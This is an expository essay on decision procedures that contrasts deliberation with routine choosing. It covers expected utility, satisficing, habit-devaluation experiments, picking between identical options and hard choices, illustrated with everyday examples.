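# Deliberation and Choosing as Two Kinds of Decision Procedure in a Reasoning Agent

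## What deliberating and choosing mean

A decision procedure is the process by which an agent that could do several things comes to do one of them. People have many such procedures, which can be sorted by whether the agent stops to think. A person deliberates when they reflect, call general principles to mind and apply them to the case. At other times the same person runs through a fixed routine and acts, which this report calls choosing. The contrast belongs to the theory of agency, the part of philosophy concerned with what it is to act and to act for reasons. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have also studied versions of it, usually under other names.

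At half past eight, Ines walks into the café beside her office, sees that the queue is short, and orders a flat white, as she has on most working days for two years. She doesn't compare it with any of the eleven other drinks on the board. That afternoon, while checking expense claims, she notices that her colleague Tom has claimed for two train journeys on days when, as far as she remembers, he was at his desk. She could report him, talk to him first, or let it go, and she spends an hour that evening thinking about what to do. The money belongs to the firm, and somebody should be held accountable for it. But a false accusation would hurt Tom badly, and her memory of the two days is not perfect. Tom also once covered for a mistake of hers, and she wonders whether she wants to let it go more because of that favour than because the evidence is thin.

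### The terms

The definitions below are stipulations and follow no particular author, because authors who separate the two procedures use different names for them.

Ines is the agent in both episodes because she acts on what she believes and wants. Her options are the actions open to her at the time. In the morning she had at least twelve, whether or not she thought about them. Her decision procedure is the process that led from those options to the action she performed, and "deciding" means going through any such process.

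A routine is a rule that links features of the situation to an action, and that the agent follows without examining it. Ines's routine might be "if the café is open and the queue is short, ask for a flat white". It could have more branches, such as what to do when the milk has run out, and still be a routine as long as she follows it without asking whether it is a good rule.

Unlike a routine, which produces an action, a principle is a general consideration that counts for or against actions in many situations and can be outweighed by other principles. "Don't accuse people on thin evidence" counts against reporting Tom, but it does not settle the matter, because the principle about the firm's money counts in favor of reporting him.

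Reflection is an agent's examination of its own motives, reasons or reasoning. Ines reflects when she asks whether her debt to Tom is biasing her view of the evidence. Deliberation is a reflective decision procedure in which the agent retrieves principles or reasons and applies them to its options, as Ines did in Tom's case. Choosing is a non-reflective decision procedure that follows a fixed routine, as when Ines chose her coffee.

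Neither definition depends on how long a decision takes. Filling in a long form line by line may take an hour and still be a routine, while ten seconds of deliberation can be enough to think of a reason against sending an angry message, see that it applies, and delete the draft. The definitions also classify episodes, not people or kinds of action. If a doctor told Ines to cut down on caffeine, she might well deliberate at the counter the next morning. A routine can also result from earlier deliberation. Perhaps Ines tried six of the drinks in her first fortnight and compared them with some care. That would explain why she has this routine, but she did none of the comparing on the morning in question.

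The boundary between deliberating and choosing is still hazy. Suppose a colleague sees Tom's claims, thinks "never inform on a workmate", and closes the file. He has recalled a principle and applied it, which sounds like deliberation, but he has examined nothing and follows the principle much as he would a routine. Whether he has deliberated depends on which definition of deliberation is used.

For the general notion there is a formal definition. *On Rational Choice and the Representation of Decision Problems* (2018) starts from a set of options, *X*, and a collection of represented decision problems, *TX*, which are ways of laying options out before the agent, for instance as a list or as a tree. A decision procedure is a function

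*P* : *TX* → *X*, with *P*(*a*) ∈ [*a*] for every represented problem *a*.

*P* takes a problem as the agent represents it and returns one of the options the problem contains. The simplest example is a procedure that always takes the first item on a list. Every list has at least one item, so the procedure always gives an answer. That answer can depend on how the problem is laid out as well as on its content. For example, a customer who always ordered the first drink on a café's menu might get a different drink if the café reprinted the menu with the same drinks in another order.

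This definition covers both deliberation and choosing, but it is too coarse to tell them apart, because a mathematical function consists only of its inputs and outputs. Suppose a second customer thinks hard about every menu and always happens to decide on the first item. She has the same function as the customer who simply takes the first item. They differ in the steps between menu and order, and the words "deliberation" and "choosing" describe those steps. The formal definition also guarantees an answer to every problem. Real deliberation does not, since Ines may well go to bed without having settled anything.

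### Two pictures of intentional action

Ines ordered a flat white intentionally, and she would have objected if the barista had handed her a tea. It is less clear whether she decided to order it, and whether deciding requires deliberating. The philosopher Philip Pettit contrasts two pictures, called here the decision picture and the deliberation picture. In the decision picture, every intentional action results from a decision. In the deliberation picture, every decision also involves deliberation, so even ordering a coffee involves some weighing of reasons.

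On the decision picture, Ines asked for a certain kind of coffee because she wanted one and believed that asking would get it. She need not have thought about the desire or the belief. Her request is harder to explain on the deliberation picture, because she does not seem to have weighed anything.

Someone who favours the deliberation picture could reply in three ways. The first is that Ines could readily tell a friend why she ordered a flat white: she likes it, and it's quick. But this shows only that she has a reason available, not that she retrieved it before she spoke to the barista. The second is that she did weigh the drinks, but too fast for her to notice. That may be true, but it is a claim about what went on in her head, and it needs its own evidence. This reply also risks making the picture true by stretching the word "deliberation". If the word covers any process that responds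 to an agent's wants and beliefs, the two pictures are the same, and the plain difference between Ines's morning and her evening needs a new name. The third reply is that Ines deliberated in the past, when she spent the first fortnight comparing drinks. This works for some routines but not others, since she might instead have picked up her order by copying her sister.

The definitions above therefore match the decision picture at least in counting the coffee order as a decision, even though it involved no deliberation. That picture also has a weakness, because it describes the morning and the evening in the same terms, as wants and beliefs leading to an act, and so leaves out what the hour of thinking contributed. The thinking plausibly changed the wants and beliefs themselves. For example, Ines's debt to Tom may influence her less once she notices how much it is affecting her.

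### Why expected utility does not separate the two

Decision theory, the standard mathematical account of rational action, ranks options by their expected utility. For an option *a*, one takes each way the world might be, *s*, multiplies its probability by the value of the result of *a* in that case, and adds up:

EU(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Suppose Ines has narrowed her options to reporting Tom or letting it go, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the claims are false. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that reporting has a value of 10 if the claims are false and −20 if they are honest, and that letting it go has a value of −5 if they are false and 0 if they are honest. Reporting then has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, and letting it go has 0.7 × (−5) + 0.3 × 0 = −3.5. Reporting ranks higher here, and does so whenever the probability that the claims are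 false is above 4/7, or about 57%.

Suppose that another clerk, who shares these values, follows a rule in the staff handbook to report any claim that two separate records contradict. Suppose also that two contradicting records always raise the probability that a claim is false above 57%, and that anything less leaves it below. The clerk will then report exactly the claims he would report if he used the formula, without multiplying anything or thinking about fairness or loyalty. Ines might reach the same verdicts by deliberating for an hour each time, and an accountant might reach them by doing the calculations in a spreadsheet. All three rank equally under the theory, because it ranks what they do and not how they decide to do it.

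In one of the best-known theorems in decision theory, Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if an agent's preferences among acts meet certain conditions, then some assignment of probabilities and utilities exists on which the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. One condition is that an agent who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* also prefers *a* to *c*. An agent that meets the conditions behaves as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything. Many decision theorists are content with this because they see the theory as a standard for judging acts, not as a procedure for choosing them.

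One can extend the theory to include the procedure by treating "think it over" as another option, with an expected utility that reflects the disutility of, say, an hour of lost sleep. The theory can then rank thinking against acting at once. This extension ranks procedures as things an agent might do, but it gives an observer who sees only the finished act no way to work out which procedure produced it.

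Computer scientists find the same gap in the agents they build. *What is an intelligent system?* (2020) notes that a reactive agent may look rational from outside even though nothing inside it works by maximising a measure of performance. It also describes a medical system that might determine a patient's treatment from patterns linking symptoms to treatments, learned from thousands of expert cases. Those patterns do not show how the drugs act on the body, so the system could recommend the right drug without containing anything that explains why it is right. The same is true of many human routines.

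It contrasts the reactive agent with a "deliberative" one, which represents its goals as explicit preferences and takes the course of action that scores best on them. This report uses the word more narrowly. A route planner that finds the shortest way home with the same algorithm every evening would be deliberative in the paper's sense. But it never examines the algorithm or its own reasons, so under this report's definitions it chooses rather than deliberates.

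### Other meanings of the same words

The term "choosing" is even more confusing, because Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser's 1977 essay *Picking and Choosing* uses it in nearly the reverse of its sense here. In the essay, choosing is taking an option for reasons that favour it, and picking is taking one option when no reason favours it over the others. Ines's evening could end in a clear case of choosing in that sense, and so could her morning, if she takes the flat white because she likes it best. The essay's distinction depends on whether the agent has a reason to prefer one option, not on whether the agent stopped to think about it.

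Jan Bergstra, a computer scientist at the University of Amsterdam, comes closer to the present usage in *Informatics Perspectives on Decision Taking* (2011), where he writes, "Choosing is more primitive than deciding and less context sensitive." He describes a decision as an action at a definite place and time by an agent who is responsible for it and has some awareness of its likely effects.

Bergstra (2012), in *Decision Taking versus Action Determination*, adds more conditions and grants that his definition is exotic. Whoever takes a decision acts in a specified role, with explicit intentions and an explicit expectation of how the decision will serve those intentions. The act must also produce a "decision outcome", a tangible piece of information such as a signed contract, which may then prompt other people to carry it out. Working out what the contract should contain comes earlier and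 is part of decision making, of which decision taking is only the last phase.

He calls everything else that agents do to settle on an action "action determination", and he thinks it is far more common. A driver who sees a traffic light turn red has to determine whether to stop, and if so, whether to brake hard or gently and whether to tolerate rolling a little over the white line. A customer whom nobody is serving has to determine whether to keep waiting, perhaps several times, until someone comes or the customer gives up and leaves. Neither produces a document, and the driver has no time to produce one.

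Bergstra's distinction between decision taking and action determination does not match the distinction between deliberation and choosing. If Ines thinks for an hour and lets the matter go, she has deliberated, but for Bergstra she has taken no decision because she has produced no decision outcome. Taking a decision can also include routine work. In Bergstra's example of a house sale, the seller checks just before the transfer that the buyer has insured the property, that all the keys are there, that the meter readings are to hand and that everyone has identification. These checks can be pure routine, yet they are part of taking a decision. Bergstra also allows that action determination may involve explicit reasoning, so it includes much of what counts here as deliberation.

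Bergstra accepts some surprising consequences of his definition. Animals take no decisions, because he finds it implausible that they produce a piece of information that encodes their intentions. Large groups of people hardly take any either, because he doubts that a large group can have intentions at all. He gives the example of the Hedwige polder, Dutch farmland that the authorities might let the tide flood again to make up for the ecological damage of giving larger ships access to Antwerp. Bergstra argues that a series of votes and similar events might bring this about without any decision in his sense, although most of those involved assume that somebody must decide on it first.

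Bergstra holds that software agents "choose without deciding". Their designers can give them explicit records of intentions, expectations and outcomes, but intelligent behaviour does not require such records. He also found it hard to imagine an artificial agent in a role with its own authority, unless it was impersonating a human being. His point about design still holds, but his point about authority is less convincing than it was in 2012, because companies now run software agents that write out plans and hand tasks to other agents. Bergstra did allow for this possibility, calling decision taking an advanced feature for such agents, not an inaccessible one. Whether they deliberate is a separate question, since an agent with no authority over anybody could still retrieve reasons, apply them to its options and examine its own reasoning as it went.

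## Ordering a drink or an ice cream by routine

Ines's rule for coffee can be very simple because the café sells the same drinks every day. At an ice cream kiosk, where the flavours change from week to week, she needs a rule with more branches. Suppose she goes there on Saturdays with her sister and follows this one:

1. If pistachio, her usual, is on the board, order it.
2. Otherwise, read down the board from the top and order the first flavour that she has not ruled out.
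3. If she has ruled out every flavour on the board, order whatever her sister orders.

She has ruled out coconut and rum-and-raisin because she dislikes them. On the first Saturday the board lists vanilla, lemon, pistachio and hazelnut. Step 1 applies, so she orders pistachio. A week later the board lists coconut, rum-and-raisin, lemon and chocolate. There is no pistachio, so she goes to step 2, passes over the first two flavours, and orders lemon without reading as far as chocolate.

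She would reach step 3 only if the kiosk had nothing left but coconut and rum-and-raisin, and she would then eat something she dislikes. That is tolerable, but if she were allergic to those flavours, the routine would need a last step such as "order nothing". She never faces a tie, since no two flavours share a place on the board. This counts as choosing because she never asks whether the rule is a good one.

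### The routine as a function of the menu

Ines's routine almost fits the formal definition of a decision procedure as a function from a represented problem to one of its options. Step 3 depends on her sister's order, which is not on the board, so the represented problem has to include that order too. If Ines comes alone on a day when she has ruled out everything, the routine selects no option.

Oliva and Zahn (2018), in *The choice environment, constraints, and rational procedures*, define procedures on lists one item at a time. A list is either a single item or an item followed by a shorter list. Step 2 can then be written as a function *F* with two clauses:

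*F*([*x*]) = *x*

*F*([*x*, *rest*]) = *x* if Ines has not ruled out *x*, and *F*(*rest*) if she has.

On the second Saturday, *F* discards coconut, then rum and raisin, and returns lemon. (If she had ruled out everything, *F* would return the last flavour on the board, which is why her routine deals with that case separately.) If the owner repaints the board with the same four flavours in the order chocolate, coconut, lemon, then rum and raisin, *F* returns chocolate.

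Oliva and Zahn call two such lists equivalent because they contain the same options. Classical choice theory describes a decision problem as a set, which has no order, so any function on sets must give the same answer for both boards. Step 2 therefore matches a function on sets only if the kiosk always writes a given set of flavours in the same order. Step 1 doesn't have this problem because it depends only on whether pistachio is on the board.

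Depending on the order can save work, though it may look like a defect. In Oliva and Zahn's example, a customer who cares only about the capacity of a hard drive sorts the search results by capacity and takes the first, without having to compare the drives one by one. How well the routine serves Ines depends partly on who writes the kiosk's board. If it lists the flavours by sales, she gets the most popular flavour she can stand. If the owner puts the tubs he most wants to empty at the top, she gets one of those.

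### Why people do not compare everything

Ines could compare four flavours in a few seconds. Thomason (2016), in *The Formalization of Practical Reasoning*, describes a harder case, in which a diner cares only about price and about which dishes and drinks go together. He notes that even a moderately sized menu and wine list allow more than 400,000 combinations. For example, choosing one each of 12 starters, 20 main courses, 5 side dishes, 12 desserts and 30 wines gives 12 × 20 × 5 × 12 × 30 = 432,000 meals, and a diner who considered each for one second would need five days and nights. Thomason also doubts that the diner has a complete ranking of the meals, and without one there may be no best meal to find.

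According to Thomason, diners typically use quick heuristics to find a reasonably good meal, notice a few alternatives, and weigh the trade-offs. He calls all of this deliberation because he uses the word for any reasoning about what to do. On the narrower definition used here, the heuristic that produces the shortlist is probably a routine, and the weighing that follows is probably brief deliberation.

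Oliva and Zahn describe a procedure in which the agent takes a default option when the menu has more than *N* items and otherwise finds the best one. Ines takes her default however short the menu is. Her café has only twelve drinks, so the size of the menu can't be what keeps her from comparing coffees. If her routine makes sense, it must be because even a quick comparison would benefit her too little to be worth making.

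### Stopping at good enough

Herbert Simon introduced satisficing, which means taking an option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. In Oliva and Zahn's version, the agent gives each item *x* a value *u*(*x*), sets a threshold *u*\*, and takes the first item on the list whose value is above the threshold, or the last item if none is. If Ines values lemon at 6, chocolate at 8 and the two flavours she dislikes at 1, then on the second Saturday she gets lemon with a threshold of 5 and chocolate with a threshold of 7.

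Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, treats satisficing as a rule for when to stop searching. Someone walking down a cafeteria line wants a balanced and reasonably tasty meal. A satisficer takes the first adequate meal, whereas an optimiser continues until the line ends or time runs out, then takes the best. A subtler optimiser also considers what she loses by searching. If *p* is the chance of finding something better, *g* the gain from finding it and *c* the loss from searching further, she stops once *p* × *g* − *c* falls below zero. For example, if *p* is 0.3, *g* is 2 and *c* is 1, the result is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4, so she stops. The satisficer might well stop at the same meal without knowing any of these three numbers.

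Schmidtz thinks satisficing is often rational because people have many goals, and time spent on one is lost to the others. The case for it is strongest when the difference between a satisfactory option and the best matters little, as with toothpaste, and when people know exactly what they want. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg told Schmidtz that he had once listed the features he wanted in a house and decided to buy the first house with at least 85% of them. The first one he saw had 85%, so he bought it. Finding the best moment to stop looking, which an optimiser might say Rosenberg should have done, is itself a search. For toothpaste, that search could easily take more time than it saves.

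This defence has limits. Suppose a seller receives simultaneous offers of $200,000 and $210,000 for a house and prefers the larger. Both are satisfactory, so being satisfactory is no reason to take the smaller. Schmidtz concludes that a choice is rational only if the agent did not recognise clearly better reasons for an alternative. In *Beyond Optimizing*, the book Schmidtz is answering, Michael Slote holds that a person of modest wants may rationally take the lesser option. His main example is a seller who accepts the first good offer although waiting a few days would carry no risk or other drawback. Schmidtz replies that this seems sensible only because turning down a good offer is risky in real housing markets, and the example excludes that risk.

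Schmidtz's argument is the stronger one, though his condition oddly implies that Ines's routine is defensible partly because it keeps her from noticing options she would prefer. She meets the condition if she prefers chocolate but orders lemon because she stopped reading there. She fails it if she reads the whole board, sees that she would clearly prefer chocolate, and still orders lemon to follow her rule.

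Satisficing is not the same as choosing, however, because an agent can also satisfice while deliberating. Ines could have deliberated about Tom's expense claims with a stopping rule, thinking only until she found an acceptable course of action.

### How much fixed rules can do

The computer scientist Jon Doyle thought AI research had shown by the late 1980s that routines can handle some subtle tasks as well as simple ones like ordering an ice cream. In the preface to *Artificial Intelligence and Rational Self-Government* (1988), he counts "the power of purely habitual behavior" among the field's major discoveries. He meant that carefully tailored but fixed sets of rigid rules could do work that people had taken for prime examples of reasoning. His evidence was the expert systems of the time, which applied such rules to specialist problems. He compared this discovery to what ethologists had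 long known, that small sets of rigid habits can produce complex building and social behaviour in animals.

Doyle adds that habit alone does not explain everything in the field, and that some techniques, and even some habits, are easier to understand as rational action. His rules were "carefully tailored", so someone had presumably thought hard about them beforehand, as people sometimes do before adopting a habit.

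### Testing for habit by spoiling the reward

Experimental psychologists can't tell from an act alone which procedure produced it, so they change the value of its outcome and see whether the agent still performs the act. Adams and Dickinson developed this method, the outcome-devaluation test, with rats. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018) describe the usual version in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the experimenters then make the pellets less desirable to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill in its home cage or by making it feel sick after eating them. They then return the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything.

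The lever must deliver no pellets during the test, because otherwise the rat could learn then that pressing now brings something unpleasant. Without pellets, the rat will hold back only if it already connects pressing with pellets and considers how little it now wants them. After moderate training, rats pressed less for the spoiled food than for food they still wanted. After extensive training, they kept pressing for the spoiled food, which psychologists call a habit.

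According to Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021), most modern accounts hold that the context triggers a habitual response directly. In their example, a professor, perhaps thinking about his research, walks to the door he has used for years although he knows it is closed for renovation. Once he realises his mistake, he heads for another door. A habit in this sense is only one kind of routine, since a person can also follow a written rule the first time they read it.

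Ines's ice cream rule shows that the test doesn't separate deliberation from choosing. Suppose a bad tub of pistachio makes her ill. She doesn't check her ruled-out flavours at step 1, so if she sticks to the rule she will order pistachio again, which counts as a habit under the test. If the lemon had made her ill instead, she would have added it to her ruled-out flavours and skipped it at step 2. Her behaviour would then count as goal-directed, though she would have reflected no more than before. Giving up an unwanted result is therefore not evidence of deliberation, though persisting with one is some evidence of a routine.

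### Stale popcorn at the cinema

The best-known test of this kind with an everyday human habit used popcorn. In a small pilot survey, 17 of 22 people said they ate popcorn at the cinema because it tasted good, or gave a similar reason. To find out whether taste governed how much people ate, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, gave boxes of popcorn to 98 people at a campus cinema and 60 people in a nearby meeting room. Some boxes held hour-old popcorn and the others held seven-day-old popcorn. The cinema group watched 15 minutes of film trailers, and the other group watched 15 minutes of music videos. The researchers weighed the boxes before and after, and asked people how often they ate popcorn at the cinema.

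People disliked the stale popcorn whether or not they had a habit of eating popcorn at the cinema. In the cinema, people with weak habits ate about 30 percentage points less of a box when the popcorn was stale than when it was fresh. For people with strong habits, the gap was about 10 points, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.16). In the meeting room, people with equally strong cinema habits ate about 23 points less when the popcorn was stale.

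In a second study, with 89 people in the cinema, some had to eat with the hand they did not normally use. Strong-habit eaters who used their usual hand again showed no significant difference between stale and fresh popcorn. Those who used the other hand ate about 13 points less of the stale popcorn than of the fresh, although this difference fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.063).

Neal and colleagues report that habitual eaters in the cinema ate the same amount of stale and fresh popcorn. Their first study does not quite show this, because the 10-point gap it found could be due to chance but could also be real. Better evidence is that the effect of staleness depended on the combination of people's habits and the setting (*p* = 0.043) and, in the second study, on the combination of their habits and the hand they ate with (*p* = 0.029). Both results are statistically significant but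 not overwhelming. The researchers also measured existing habits rather than creating them, so frequent popcorn eaters may differ from other people in some other way that affects the results.

### Trying to create habits by repetition

An experimenter can avoid that last problem by randomly assigning people to more or less practice. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues did this with 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. People with three days of training kept pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of, while people with one day of training cut back. De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments with a total of 304 people. The last two experiments closely copied Tricomi's.

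| Task | People | Training compared | Did more training increase persistence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No (*p* = 0.19) |
| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | Not clearly (*p* = 0.062) |
| Press keys to win coins | 43 | 32 and 160 trials per signal, in the same people | No (*p* = 0.21) |
| Press keys for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | 1 or 3 days | No |
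| Press keys for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | 1 or 3 days | No |

In the first experiment, the researchers devalued one response by disconnecting the electrode on one wrist. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74% on average, compared with 2% for the other wrist, and people with more practice did not adjust significantly less. The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect of practice, but the group with 96 trials per signal adjusted as well as the group with 4, which is hard to reconcile with habits growing stronger with practice. In each of the two snack experiments, the data were nearly four times as probable if extra training made no difference as if it did. The extra training was substantial. In the first snack experiment, the three-day group pressed the keys 8,642 times on average, compared with 1,897 for the one-day group.

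De Wit and colleagues caution against reading too much into null results. Three days may be too short to form a habit, since one diary study found that people took 66 days on average, with a range from 18 to 254. Or people may form habits in the laboratory but easily override them because they are paying attention to the task.

Later attempts to repeat Tricomi's result have also failed, including a multi-site study by Pool and colleagues and a study by Gera and colleagues that used a brain scanner, as the original had. Both teams noticed that most people in both training groups had failed to adjust, and suggested that a single day had been enough to form a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected a simpler explanation, that many of these people still wanted the food. Someone who feels full may keep earning sweets to eat later,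 or just out of boredom.

They therefore replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and after training told people that one of the two would now cost them money. Of the 107 students they analysed, 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Again, extra training made no significant difference (*p* = 0.17), but this time 71 of the 107 adjusted strongly, and most of the rest adjusted somewhat. Those who adjusted less also tended to rate the devalued reward as more pleasant, and Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar, though weak, relation when they reanalysed the two earlier data sets. So some people who seemed to be acting from habit were probably pursuing a reward they still wanted.

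*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (2025) reports that a different test, which weakens the link between the act and its reward, also failed to detect habits after three days of training.

Two newer designs did find an effect of practice. Gera, Barak and Schonberg (2023), in *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, ran the experiment on people's own phones instead of in a laboratory. Players could open a game at any time to dig for gold worth real money, at a small cost per visit. Some players saw a message on the third day, and others on the tenth, that their warehouse was full, so further visits that day could only lose them gold. The researchers estimated that visits fell by about 88% from the day before in the short-training group, and by 77% and 72% in the two groups that had played for longer. The difference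 was significant, but the researchers had to replace their planned statistical model because it did not fit the data, and an index of how far each person adjusted did not differ between short and long training.

Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, looked for habits early in people's responses. People spent either 200 or 600 trials learning which keys moved a figure around a maze, then learned a second set of rules in which two of the keys had swapped roles. The test mixed the two sets and allowed people to correct themselves. Those with more practice mistakenly followed the first set of rules more often, but mainly in responses made about 0.5 to 1.5 seconds after the signal. The difference had largely disappeared by two to three seconds.

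These slips were much briefer than the stale-popcorn eating in the cinema, which went on for a quarter of an hour. People in the maze may have had more reason to correct themselves, because they scored a point for each correct response. The cinema audience was watching trailers, and a mouthful of stale popcorn did them little harm. Ines is more like the cinema audience, since she has other things on her mind and loses little if a flat white is not quite what she would have enjoyed most that morning.

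## Taking one of several identical items

Ines wants tomato soup for lunch, and the supermarket has two dozen cans of her usual brand, all the same size and price. Her hunger is a reason to take a can, but not a reason to take any particular can over another. A routine like her ice cream rule, which goes by flavour, can't help her because every can has the same flavour. She takes one anyway, probably within a second or so.

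Leibniz thought that nobody could do quite what Ines seems to do. Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* quotes his *Theodicy* of 1710: "In things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". He argued that a choice must have some reason or principle behind it. He knew that people do not starve in front of equally good food, but he held that true indifference never arises, because perceptions too small to notice always incline the will towards one option.

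The puzzle is much older than Leibniz. *Don't Be an Ass* (Champagne, 2015) recounts how the medieval theologian al-Ghazali imagined a hungry man in front of two equally tempting dates and concluded that people must be able to differentiate between two similar things. Europeans came to know the problem as Buridan's ass, after the French philosopher Jean Buridan. In that version, a hungry donkey stands midway between two equal piles of hay and goes to neither because it has no reason to choose one over the other.

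### Why an agent needs to be able to pick

Ines picks her can, in Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's sense, because she has no reason to prefer it to the others. In *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit gives the example of a guest whose host holds out a bowl of candies. The guest believes that the candies are identical, may take only one, and would rather have one than none. A guest who could take the whole bowl would not need to single out a candy, and one who would rather have none could decline.

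An agent that acts for reasons also needs some way to act when its reasons are equal. Suppose it could take an option only if it had more reason to take that option than any other. Faced with two identical cans of soup, it would have equal reason to take each, so it could take neither. It would then go without lunch, even though it had more reason to take either can.

A follower of Leibniz could reply that the reasons are never quite equal, since two cans may differ in weight by a fraction of a gram. Champagne answers that a shopper who learns the exact weights is in a new situation, and her decision then does not explain what she did before she knew them. Another reply is that something the shopper is unaware of determines which can she takes. The philosopher Jon Elster, for example, suggests that one option might stand out visually. Champagne objects that this turns picking back into a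 decision for a reason.

Champagne's answer about the weights is convincing, but his objection to Elster is less so. A gleam on one can might cause Ines to reach for it without giving her any reason to want it. Stone (2011), in *The Concept of Picking*, describes picking as falling back on a causal process that has nothing to do with reasons. Leibniz could then be right that every pick has an explanation, and wrong only that the explanation must be a reason.

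An agent can pick between options that differ. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser thought picking was common because people often don't know how their options differ, or know but don't care, according to Pettigrew's review of Ullmann-Margalit's collected essays, *Normal Rationality*. A pick can also matter a great deal. If Ines has to leave a burning building by one of two doors and has no idea which leads to the stairs, her reasons are as evenly balanced as they are with the soup. She may also pick when she could have found a reason, for instance by booking one of several decent hotels without comparing them because the comparison would take an evening.

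### Deciding how to break ties

People who face the same tie every week can settle it in advance. In Pettigrew's example, a shopper decides always to take the left-hand can. Pettigrew calls this a second-order decision, a decision about how to make other decisions. This rule saves the shopper from hesitating and probably takes less effort than picking at random each time.

It could also mislead an economist who infers people's preferences from what they take. After watching Ines take the left-hand can for fifty weeks, the economist might conclude that she prefers cans on the left, when she adopted the rule because she doesn't care which can she gets. The economist could test this by putting a sticker worth one penny on a can to the right. If Ines is indifferent between the cans and notices the sticker, she will take that can.

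Some tie-breaking rules have better reasons behind them. Pettigrew describes Ullmann-Margalit's account of the presumption of innocence, under which a court acquits when the evidence is evenly balanced. Society could have adopted the opposite rule, but most people think convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. Leaving judges to pick would also be unfair, since they might break ties in a haphazard or discriminatory way.

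Stone separates picking from three other ways of settling on an option without reasons that single it out: acting on a brute desire, following a hunch, and holding a formal lottery. Ines picks when her hand simply goes to one of the cans. She acts on a brute desire if she is suddenly taken with the blue mug in her cupboard and uses it instead of the green one, though she sees nothing better about it. She follows a hunch if she joins the left-hand queue at the checkout because she has a feeling it will move faster. She and her sister hold a formal lottery if they both want the last can of soup and toss a coin for it.

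With the mug, Ines does prefer one option, even though she cannot say what is good about it. A hunch, unlike her pick of a can of soup, can turn out to be wrong, because it is a belief about which option is better. Tossing a coin requires her and her sister to agree to it and to accept the result.

Stone holds that picking and reasoned selection are equally desirable in the right circumstances but need different kinds of justification. Ines has to justify leaving the choice to a process that ignores reasons, but not taking this can rather than that one. This is easy for soup, because she has no relevant reasons left to ignore. The same test helps her decide which of the four processes to use. A coin toss is worth the trouble when someone else has a stake in the result and might suspect favouritism. She should probably follow a hunch about queues only if her past hunches about them have been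 right more often than chance. A brute desire is a harmless way to choose between two mugs, but it would be a poor way to decide which of two equally qualified people to hire.

### Narrowing the options before picking

Reasons can do part of the work even when they do not single out one option. On a two-stage view of rational decision, the agent first uses reasons to rule options out, and then picks from those that remain, which form the permissible set. Suppose the shop also sells lentil and mushroom soup, and Ines gives each a score for taste:

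| Soup | Price | Taste, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lentil | £1.20 | 6 |
| Tomato | £1.50 | 8 |
| Mushroom | £1.60 | 7 |

She can rule out mushroom at once, because it costs more than tomato and she likes it less. Lentil is cheaper than tomato but not as good, so the choice between them depends on how she trades money against taste. If each point of taste is worth 20p to her, the two extra points for tomato are worth 40p and cost only 30p. She should then buy tomato, and only has to pick a can.

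If *X* is the set of options and *y* ≻ *x* means that the agent strictly prefers *y* to *x*, the permissible set is

*M*(*X*) = {*x* ∈ *X* : there is no *y* ∈ *X* with *y* ≻ *x*}.

Maximising expected utility is a special case of this procedure. It usually leaves a single option, so the second stage is easy to overlook. But if a point of taste were worth exactly 15p to Ines, the extra taste would be worth the extra cost of 30p, so *M*(*X*) would contain both lentil and tomato.

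She may well have no exact figure. Suppose anything from 10p to 20p a point seems reasonable to her, and she prefers one soup to another only if it is better at every figure in that range. Tomato is still better than mushroom at every figure. But lentil is better than tomato by 10p if a point is worth 10p, and tomato is better than lentil by 10p if a point is worth 20p. She therefore prefers neither lentil nor tomato to the other, so both are permissible.

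Before picking, Ines could look for another principle, such as not spending more than £1.40 on a weekday lunch, which would rule out tomato. An option is permissible in this sense if she has not yet found a reason to rule it out, though she might find one if she thought longer. The search is unlikely to be worth her time for a can of soup.

One objection is that a series of permissible picks can leave an agent worse off. Suppose Ines is holding a can of lentil soup with a penny off. She swaps it for tomato, then swaps the tomato for a full-price can of lentil. Each swap is permissible because she prefers neither can to the other, yet she ends up with something plainly worse than what she started with. She can avoid this by remembering what she has given up and refusing anything worse, but then what she may pick depends on what she has already turned down as well as what is on the shelf.

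### Hard choices

Ines has no preference between lentil and tomato soup, whether a point of taste is worth exactly 15p to her or somewhere between 10p and 20p. Her choice differs between the two cases if the lentil soup becomes a penny cheaper. If a point is worth exactly 15p, lentil is now a penny ahead and she should buy it. If a point is worth somewhere between 10p and 20p, tomato is still 9p ahead at 20p, so she still has no preference. In this second case the soups cannot have been equal, because a small improvement to one of two equal options makes it the better one.

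Philosophers call this the small-improvement test, and Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, uses it to define a hard choice as one in which neither option is better but the two are not equal. Wang's main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to decide whether to join the Free French forces against the Nazis or stay at home with his elderly mother. Improving one option slightly, say by letting him contribute a little more to the war, would not settle the choice. Wang thinks the choice would remain hard even if the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute and how his mother would fare. A minority of philosophers hold that one option is always better, or the two are equal, and that people don't know which.

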